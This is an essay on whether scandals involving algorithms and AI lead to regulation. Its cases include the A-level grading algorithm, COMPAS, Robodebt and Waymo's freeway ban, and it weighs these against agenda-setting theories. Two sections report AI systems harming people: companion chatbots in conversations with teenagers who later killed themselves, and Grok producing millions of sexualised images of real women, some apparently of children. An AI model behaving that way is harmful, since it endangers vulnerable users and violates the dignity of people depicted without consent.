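The statistics regulator published its review in March 2021. It concluded that all the teams had acted with integrity but had been overconfident that a model could choose the right grade for each pupil while holding national standards steady. Staff had done little checking of individual results before results day, even though the extreme cases that journalists later found were predictable. The regulator also worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models altogether.

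Its recommendations concerned leadership and guidance. They included a directory of guidance on using models, advice on testing whether the public would accept a model, and a clear division of responsibility between the minister who commissions a model and the officials who build it. None of them created a legal duty.

The most visible later reform is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government launched in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a form explaining what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it and how staff oversee it, and the government publishes the form online. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. In February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to use it, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for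 public sector bodies*. Departments can withhold information that might, for example, harm law enforcement or let people cheat the system.

The requirement is government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and departments were slow to follow it. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the announcement. Publication then sped up, and by May 2025 central government had published 26 records within a few months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The records covered tools such as one that selects garages for inspection and the supercomputer behind the national weather forecast. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* later counted only 59 systems on the register and said that a mandate alone does not bring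 immediate action. Departments first have to find out which algorithms they have, so nobody can calculate what proportion they have registered.

The register passes the timing check, since it appeared 15 months after the grades scandal, but the government had been preparing for something like it. In 2018 a parliamentary committee had asked ministers to publish a list of important algorithms. That year ministers also commissioned a review of bias in algorithms from a new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The review's final report, in November 2020, recommended compulsory transparency. The centre's chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired Ofqual.

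Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of algorithms in September 2020 without an exam scandal, which also weakens the link between the A-level scandal and the British proposal. The scandal probably made the proposal more urgent and gave its supporters a widely recognised example.

The register only partly addresses what went wrong. Ofqual's report on results day contained far more detail than any record on the register, and publishing it did not calm the public. A record could have helped if it had appeared in April or May, when statisticians still had time to object. The government seems unsure how much the records achieve, since officials did not assess their effect on public trust until March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*.

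### Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions

In August 2020, during the Brexit transition period, the EU's GDPR still applied directly in Britain. It generally barred organisations from making important decisions about people without human involvement, unless a contract required the decision, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly agreed.

Ofqual said the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions did not apply, because teachers and exam board staff took part in the process. The ICO repeated Ofqual's position in a statement the day after the results, and the government dropped the grades before any court could examine it. Whether the restriction applied depends on what counts as human involvement. Teachers had ranked the pupils, but in a large class nobody decided which grade a particular pupil should get.

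The UK GDPR, which took over at the end of 2020, kept the general ban until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that ban. Since early 2026, an organisation has been able to make such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. Under the Act, a decision counts as automated if no human was *meaningfully* involved, which would make Ofqual's 2020 argument harder to sustain.

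The change may be modest for a body like Ofqual, since the old rules already let public authorities automate decisions that the law authorised. Private companies gained more, because a lender or an employer that once needed a contract or explicit consent can now often rely on its own legitimate interests.

The scandal did not cause this reform. In June 2021, ten months after the reversal, a government task force proposed removing the restriction altogether because it burdened companies using AI. A Conservative bill to loosen it ran out of time before the 2024 election, and the Labour government then passed a similar change. Both main parties decided that the law was too strict, even after seeing the political damage an unpopular algorithm could do to a minister.

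### Was the fault in the code or in the aim?

Ofqual's figures show that most of the downgrades followed from the instruction to keep results close to those of earlier years. The teachers' grades exceeded the 2019 results by 6.2 percentage points at A*, 12.5 at A or above, 13.8 at B or above, 11.5 at C or above, 5.6 at D or above and 2.2 at E or above. These gaps total 51.8 points, so the teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than the 2019 results. To restore the 2019 pattern exactly, any method would have had to lower about 52% of entries by one grade, or fewer entries by more than one. Ofqual's model took away fewer grades than that, mainly because of the small-class exemption.

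Ministers had not told Ofqual which pupils should lose out. Who lost out followed from the decision to tie each school's grades to its past results. Ofqual could have given teachers' grades some weight in large classes, but it feared rewarding the most generous schools and had no data to test such a method. The lack of checks on extreme cases is harder to defend. The 25,000 results that fell by two or more grades averaged nine or ten per school or college, and teachers could probably have reviewed them in July.

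The experience of the other UK nations also suggests that the aim was a problem. The four regulators used different models, and all four lost the public's confidence. This evidence is limited because every model relied to some extent on schools' past results, but it does suggest that better programming at Ofqual would not have been enough.

A more accurate model would have met the same moral objection, that a pupil could miss an A without sitting the exam because of how earlier pupils at her school had done in 2017.

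On 17 August, ministers abandoned both the algorithm and its aim of keeping results stable. After insisting on stable results for five months, they accepted a rise in top grades that Ofqual had called implausible. Ofqual would not have needed an algorithm if ministers had been willing to accept that rise in March.

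## Which cases break the pattern?

A scandal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a new rule. An investigation of a court algorithm in 2016 and a death under an Uber test car in 2018 drew worldwide attention but led to very little binding law. An academic audit of face-analysis software changed the products it criticised without any public outcry. In Australia and the Netherlands, governments kept running unlawful benefit schemes through years of bad publicity. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, although the company's safety statistics were excellent. Whether officials already had a rule to apply or a bill to amend explains these outcomes better than the size of the scandal does.

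### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. In one of the article's examples, Brisha Borden, a Black teenager who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, got a higher score than Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery.

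Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for everyone, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. This was also broadly true. Researchers soon proved that when one group reoffends more often than another, no imperfect tool can have the same error rates for both groups and also give warnings that mean the same thing for both.

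Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, or 40% of the 500 who will not reoffend. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, or about 17% of the 700 who will not reoffend. People who will not reoffend are therefore much less likely to be wrongly flagged in the second group, even though a flag is equally reliable for a judge in both.

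Two months after the article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, who had objected when a judge consulted his COMPAS score at sentencing. The court let judges keep using the software but required a written warning that, among other things, some studies had raised questions about whether the scores overstate minority offenders' risk. The court cited ProPublica's analysis, but Loomis had begun his challenge before the article appeared, so the article influenced the wording of the warning at most.

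Legislators then asked for more risk scores. The First Step Act of 2018 ordered the US Justice Department to build a risk-scoring tool for federal prisoners. It also told officials to check for racial disparities by comparing reoffending among similarly classified prisoners, which is close to the measure Northpointe had defended. Idaho went furthest in the other direction. A bill there would have required proof that pretrial tools were free of bias, but the version that passed in 2019 required only that the public could inspect them, which lawmakers could agree on without first settling what bias meant.

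### The Uber death in Arizona

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators at the NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept discarding its earlier predictions of where she was going. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, and they had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone.

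The facts were clear when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Eight days later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test but did not change the rules for other companies. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable and later charged the car's safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In 2021 Arizona's legislature wrote the governor's permissive approach into law. The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, but NHTSA kept them voluntary. In 2021, however, NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes, including those involving driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars.

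Herzberg's death may have had more effect on a bill that never passed. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to exempt large numbers of driverless cars from federal standards and to stop states from setting their own. The Senate's version stalled and expired at the end of 2018, and senators who opposed it cited the Tempe crash. They had been blocking the bill before the crash, so at most Herzberg's death strengthened an existing objection. It probably helped preserve states' power to regulate the cars, which mattered in California eight years later.

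### Gender Shades and the federal tests

In *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The usual test collections showed mostly light-skinned people, so they gathered 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and graded each person's skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use.

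Overall, the three products were right 88% to 94% of the time. When the researchers split the results by sex and skin tone, the error rate for lighter-skinned men was below 1% for every company, while for darker-skinned women it ranged from 21% to 35%. A company that checked only its overall accuracy, or only compared men with women, would have missed how high the error rate was for darker-skinned women.

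Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | In *Gender Shades* | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The two audits are better evidence of cause than most scandals offer, because they include something like a control group. The named companies improved sharply within about a year, while the others still had error rates like those in the first audit. The comparison is imperfect because the companies were not named at random, and some may already have been working on a fix. Better training data was also a cheap fix that made the product easier to sell. Amazon disputed the second audit, arguing that guessing someone's sex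 is a different task from recognising a face.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) answered much of that objection in December 2019. It tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs. Many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A few had no detectable gap, so the problem was avoidable.

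Some lawmakers acted on accuracy before any mass protest. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, partly out of concern about racial injustice and partly from a general dislike of surveillance. In March 2020 Washington State passed a law requiring suppliers to let independent testers check their software for unequal performance. A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests spread across the country. Within 17 days of the murder, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress passed a law.

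No new measurement came out in those 17 days, so the protests explain the timing, but they don't as easily explain why companies that sold face recognition were among the first to respond. Campaigners and journalists had been citing the audits for two years by then, so a firm that wanted to show concern about racist policing already knew which of its products had drawn criticism. The pauses were voluntary. Congress passed no law, and Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021.

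The evidence had a more lasting effect in state law. Virginia largely barred local police from using face recognition in 2021. A year later, after attention had faded, legislators allowed it again on condition that the software had scored at least 98% in NIST's tests, with minimal differences between demographic groups.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

From 2016, Australia's government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. Claimants report their income every fortnight, but the scheme divided their annual income from tax records evenly across the year and treated any difference from the reports as a debt. Suppose a student earned A$1,560 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claimed benefits. Her income averaged A$780 a fortnight over the year, so the scheme would count A$780 as unreported income for every fortnight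 she claimed. She would then have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

The error can be understood without statistics, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. By January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts. That March Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, began ruling that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so there was no binding decision, and it kept using the method for more than two years. It stopped in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared Deanna Amato's debt invalid. By then it had asserted at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

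The Dutch scandal ran even longer. The tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded that they repay the whole year's benefit. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, with foreign nationality counted as a sign of risk. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority, and one of its legal advisers wrote that it should compensate parents. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, two members of parliament and a parents' lawyer pursued the case until a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020. The government resigned a month later, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election.

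In both countries, experts established what was wrong years before the state admitted it. Publicity gave victims the lawyers and allies to press for that admission, and a court or an inquiry with power to demand documents finally forced it. The legal changes mostly dealt with the harm itself. The Dutch parliament softened the all-or-nothing repayment rule in 2020, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. Rules about automation came later and were weaker. The Netherlands opened an algorithm register in December 2022 and set up a coordinating supervisor the next month. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in 2023, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024.

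In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the model chose whom to investigate, but the repayment rule ruined families. The rule would have ruined some of them even if the model had been more accurate.

### Companion chatbots and undressing apps

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions. His mother sued the company that October. In January 2025, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, died in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The governor signed SB 243 on 13 October.

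The law requires operators to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to crisis services. Operators must also remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take steps to keep sexual material from them. Families can sue for $1,000 per violation. These provisions closely match the circumstances of the deaths. Experts also played a part, since the campaign group Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists had tested companion apps and judged them unsafe for anyone under 18.

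The same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it. The deaths explain why California passed a law but not why it passed the milder bill, because the same deaths were behind both. The lobbying and the governor's fear of a general ban for teenagers explain that choice. New York had already enacted similar safeguards in May 2025, but Setzer's story was national news, so New York is not an example of a state acting without a scandal.

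The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, depended even more on good timing. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators opened investigations under existing law, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and X restricted it within weeks.

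Researchers had documented the problem long before the Grok story broke. Deeptrace reported in 2019 that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic. A year later, under its new name Sensity, it found that users of a single Telegram bot had altered pictures of more than 100,000 women. The AI Act of 2024 still contained no ban on nudification. When the Grok story broke, the EU was already amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 chiefly to simplify and delay some obligations. The Commission's draft had no clause on nudification, but the Parliament and the member states added one, which has applied since 2 December 2026. If the Act had not already been open for amendment, the outrage would probably have led to a new proposal and several years of negotiation.

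### Waymo's record and California's order

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Its own analysis gives the strongest support for the claim that regulators react to incidents and ignore evidence. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77, which means its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, a difference of 841.

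The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found a similar pattern over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for people, after excluding minor scrapes that a human driver would never have reported. The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco, at 35% fewer crashes.

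According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had new software on all of them by 29 June.

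The incursions resumed in October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three more after another software update. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, gives a slightly different date for those three, saying the cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. Video of the encounter spread widely.

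On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing without a human on California's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in every other state. It said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

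### Why the order may still be reasonable

The 82% figure does not cover freeways. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers only on surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. The IIHS study has the same gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways in the study period, and that freeways account for 22% of the crashes human drivers report to police. The newspaper adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the chance that a crash injures anyone. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment are also down 82%, which is a good answer, but only for city streets.

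The figure also counts only crashes, so a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone does not add to it, and none of the 2026 incursions did. The DMV was worried about road crews. Its spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars had repeatedly entered active zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

The absence of injuries is also not very reassuring when there are so few incursions. Even if all eleven in the autumn were harmless, the chance of hitting someone could still be as high as 24% per incursion, because at that rate eleven harmless incursions in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The real chance is probably far lower, but eleven incursions are too few to establish that. The cars also entered in groups, so these incursions provide less information than eleven separate events would.

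Cars that share software share its mistakes. A human driver who misreads a row of cones affects only one car, but seven Waymos made similar mistakes on the same day, after the software had supposedly been fixed. The DMV had already imposed restrictions and accepted corrective action after May, so by November it had evidence about Waymo's repairs as well as its cars.

A serious objection is that the order could cause more injuries than it prevents. Passengers who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway will mostly go in cars with human drivers, who may well be more dangerous. In an invented example, the ban moves two million miles a month to human drivers, who have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and Waymo would have had 80% fewer. The ban then causes 1.6 extra injury crashes a month. If Waymos would have entered eight construction zones a month with a 5% chance of hitting somebody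 each time, the ban prevents 0.4 crashes. If the chance is 25%, it prevents two, and a worker on foot is likely to be hurt worse than a driver with a seat belt. Nobody has the freeway data to work out the real balance.

The uncertainty favours the kind of temporary, narrow restriction the DMV chose. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and it may test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. It can return to freeways once it shows that its vehicles handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Only Waymo can produce this evidence, and the order gives it a strong reason to do so quickly. If Waymo produces good freeway data and the DMV keeps the ban anyway, it will look much more like a viral video outweighed the statistics.

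It is hard to know how much the video mattered. The DMV cited the encounter but relied mainly on the construction incursions, which were documented in incident records that amount to technical evidence. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's past miles may not reflect its current software, which keeps changing, and that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. The order concerns one fault on one kind of road and does not require that level of safety.

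### What separates the cases

The table sorts the eight cases by four features that could plausibly explain the results.

| Case | Identifiable victims | Clear blame | Ready rule | Opponent able to resist | Main binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Yes | No | No | Yes | A warning to judges in Wisconsin |
| Uber | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Suspension of one company |
| Gender Shades | No | Yes | No | Yes, until 2020 | Some city and state laws |
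| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Yes, existing law | Yes, for three years | Debts cancelled and repaid |
| Dutch benefits | Yes | Yes, eventually | Partly | Yes, for years | Softer repayment rule, fines |
| Companion chatbots | Yes | Disputed in court | Yes, a bill | Partly | Californian law |
| Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes, an open amendment | Hardly | EU ban |
| Waymo | No | Yes | Yes, a permit | Hardly | Freeway ban |

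Identifiable victims do not distinguish the cases that led to binding rules from those that did not. Very little binding law followed the cases of Elaine Herzberg and Brisha Borden, whose names and photographs were public, while the DMV acted to protect road workers although none had been hit. Who the victims are may matter more than whether the public can picture them. Children who died and women whose pictures strangers had altered won sympathy that criminal defendants rarely get, and that welfare claimants in Australia and the Netherlands got only after years. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that, where no law supported the victims, organisations tended to get fuller responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

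Clear blame helps a controversy change regulation, mostly by removing an excuse. Northpointe could defend COMPAS with a correct statistical argument, and Uber could point to an operator who was watching television. X had little defense for Grok. But the Australian government was plainly responsible for Robodebt and still held out for three years, so clear blame does little when the responsible party can ignore it.

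Whether a usable rule already existed best explains the outcomes. A regulator can restrict an existing permit within days, and legislators can amend an open bill within months. Where neither exists, public attention usually fades before regulation changes. Robodebt seems to be an exception, because the scheme ran for years even though its debts were unlawful from the start. The rule existed, but the department avoided the courts that could have enforced it. An existing rule therefore also needs someone with the power and willingness to enforce it.

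Eight cases, chosen because they differ and classified by someone who knows how each ended, cannot prove any of this. It is also easier to notice that a rule was ready after somebody has used it. A larger sample measures only the weakest kind of change. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) searched news reports of 480 AI incidents for keywords and found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of them, usually after harm and under outside pressure. Withdrawal therefore seems common regardless of the law. The paper also found that companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Companies that detected incidents themselves complied with EU monitoring duties far more often, but the paper used the method of detection to judge compliance, so that result is close to circular.

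Driverless cars offer a better comparison, because the technology is similar and the states differ. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. California's DMV revoked the registrations of the 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed the company and required no such permit. Herzberg died there fifteen months later, and when the governor suspended Uber, Arizona still had no permit system to tighten. California used its system again after a car run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. California State Assembly records show that Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the state has since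 added stricter safety criteria, wider data reporting and more enforcement tools. The DMV could therefore bar Waymo from freeways and leave the rest of its service running.

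## Why does a visible event move policy when a report does not?

Most political scientists who study this question explain it by attention. Legislators can deal with only a few problems at a time. A report competes with hundreds of others for their attention, while an event shows everyone the same problem on the same day. Researchers disagree about whether turning that attention into a rule takes a solution that somebody has already drafted, a group organised to demand one, or alarm that grows as people repeat it. The evidence is much better on how events attract attention than on how attention becomes law.

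### The solution has to exist first

John Kingdon interviewed Washington officials and lobbyists about health and transport in the late 1970s. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams of activity that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, a focusing event, a worsening statistic or feedback on an existing programme leads officials to see a condition as a problem that needs action. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals and drop the ones that are unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to the people who would have to adopt them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

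Someone has to join the three streams while a policy window is open, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. Most windows close before anyone uses them, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to design a solution from scratch.

Several of the cases fit this account. California's legislators had the text of a petition to work from, and the EU was already amending its AI Act when the Grok story broke. English ministers could replace the A-level algorithm's results with teachers' grades within four days partly because schools had already submitted those grades. If Kingdon is right, a report that changes nothing for years may still matter, because legislators may base their draft on it after an event.

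The theory is hard to refute, since almost every law has a problem, a draft and some supportive politicians behind it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say it is meant for ambiguous conditions, in which people can think about the same problem in different ways. It was also developed in a country with competing parties and lobbies. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applies it to the Gulf monarchies, where rulers' top-down plans, such as Vision 2030, drive the streams. Public outcry presumably counts for less there.

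### Which disasters get a hearing

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines why some disasters draw more political attention than others. It compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power accidents in the United States, measuring attention by news coverage and congressional testimony. His lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list five things that should raise attention: media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many people or groups mobilise to discuss it, and the tone of what they say about existing policy.

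Birkland writes in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* that, for most disasters, attention to the problems an event revealed rose with coverage and damage. But the internal politics of each hazard also made a large difference. His model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, which he attributed to earthquakes involving more politics. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for research and safer buildings, so when an earthquake struck, they were ready to make their case. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby, and hearings after a storm dealt mostly with relief for the places it had hit.

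A visible event is more likely to produce a rule when people with relevant expertise are ready to act on it. Suppose an earthquake and a hurricane are equally visible and each does $5 billion of damage. After the earthquake, engineers tell Congress which kinds of building collapsed and what a better code would require. After the hurricane, mayors ask for money. Only the earthquake is likely to produce a rule. The data scandals show something similar. The ACLU sued Clearview four months after the company was exposed, under a statute that the ACLU's lawyers already knew how to use, while the welfare claimants pursued by Australia's Robodebt scheme took years to get their case before a federal court.

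An event can also draw attention away from a serious risk. In later work, Birkland argued that the American government's focus on terrorism after September 2001 helped weaken its ability to manage disasters, as became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

Birkland measured attention, and Congress can hold a hearing without changing anything. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) studied several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. They found that institutional friction increased at each later stage of policymaking in all three countries. An event that easily produces a hearing may therefore not produce a law.

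### Decades of calm and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observe that most policies hardly change from year to year while a few change enormously, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* explains the calm periods by negative feedback. When one group gains too much, its rivals mobilise and push policy back.

A policy can stay stable for decades under what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on an agreed image of the policy, such as "cheap, clean energy", and on a venue, which is a committee or agency with the authority to decide. The venue's rules determine who counts as an insider. Outsiders who want radical change are easy to dismiss as uninformed or irresponsible, and many expert critics are outsiders, however good their evidence is.

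Change comes through positive feedback, in which each step makes the next more likely. Baumgartner and Jones give two mechanisms. The first is mimicry. People join a protest, back a candidate or support a bill partly because others are doing so, and once enough have joined, the rest follow quickly. The second is a shift of attention. Most policies have many sides, and people judge them by one or two at a time. A legislator who judged face search by how many suspects it helps police find may, after a scandal, judge it by whether anyone agreed to be in the database. Her beliefs about its accuracy need not have changed, so a better accuracy study would not have had the same effect.

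Their best-known case is American nuclear power. Press coverage turned critical around 1970, and opponents took the issue to new congressional committees, state governments and the courts. The policy monopoly was already breaking up by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the event people remember may come late in the process.

Public budgets provide the broadest evidence. *A general empirical law of public budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared many Western democracies and found that spending mostly changes by small amounts and occasionally by very large ones, in both presidential and parliamentary systems. It described these changes as following a power law, in which extreme changes are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), summarised in *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*, later warned that the usual graphs are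 a poor test for power laws, but the pattern of many small changes and a few huge ones does not depend on the exact shape of the curve. However, budgets do not show that visible events caused the large changes, because elections, recessions and wars could produce the same pattern.

### How long attention lasts

Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem follows a cycle. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry, often while conditions are at their worst. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people eager to solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, interest declines, and another problem takes its place. According to the political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in Washington Monthly, news coverage of American mass shootings follows this course, surging after an attack and then falling unless new events keep journalists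 interested.

Downs based his idea on his impression of the environmental movement, without measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak. The 1940s accounted for 61% of the changes in defence, and the 1970s for 54% of those in energy. Government activity peaked during the peak of public concern or just after it.

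Activity also seemed to stay higher after the peak than before it, by an average of 66% in the five areas where a comparison was possible. The last "decade" runs to mid-1982, though, which inflates the later totals. Per year, changes to welfare bodies were about twice as frequent after their 1960s peak as before it (2.0 against 1.0), while changes to transport bodies were slightly less frequent (1.8 against 2.2). So a surge of attention sometimes leaves government more active, but not always. New agencies also employ people who will defend the policy after the public loses interest, which gives campaigners a reason to seek an institution as well as a promise.

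### Availability cascades

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can spread a belief through a society. Some people who know little about a risk adopt the view that others seem to hold, and some keep their doubts quiet to avoid disapproval. Each person who speaks up makes the risk easier to think of, so it seems more likely to the next person.

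The main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a canal where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. Heavy rain made the canal overflow in 1976, and local newspapers reported burns and black sludge. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours, and President Carter declared an emergency. In early 1980 the state governor appointed a panel of experts, which endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its finding had almost no influence. That May the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on an unreviewed study that had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then held two federal officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Scientists later discredited the study.

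Congress passed the Superfund law that year to clean up waste sites, with $1.6 billion for the first five years, and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Follow-up studies cited in the paper found no abnormal health trends among residents. Later work by the state health department did find somewhat more premature births and birth defects than expected among some of the residents' children, so the alarm may have been partly justified.

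Kuran and Sunstein also record that the Environmental Protection Agency was drafting an ambitious law on waste sites before Love Canal drew publicity in 1978. The publicity therefore explains why Congress acted in 1980 better than it explains the law's contents. They chose their cases to show costly mistakes, but they accept that a cascade can also do good by forcing a debate on a neglected problem. Cambridge Analytica seems to have done this, at least on Facebook's handling of data.

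### What American officials cited

Official documents should mention scandals if scandals set the agenda for AI. In Schiff (2023), *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, only ten of 63 documents on AI that the US government published between 2016 and 2020 mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the events, statistics, problems and solutions they mentioned. Nearly 96% of the focusing events were of kinds he called traditional, such as technical advances, adoption by industry, military rivalry and AI victories at games. Of the statistics used to show a problem, 84% were also traditional. The most common problem was that the country might fail to gain the benefits of AI.

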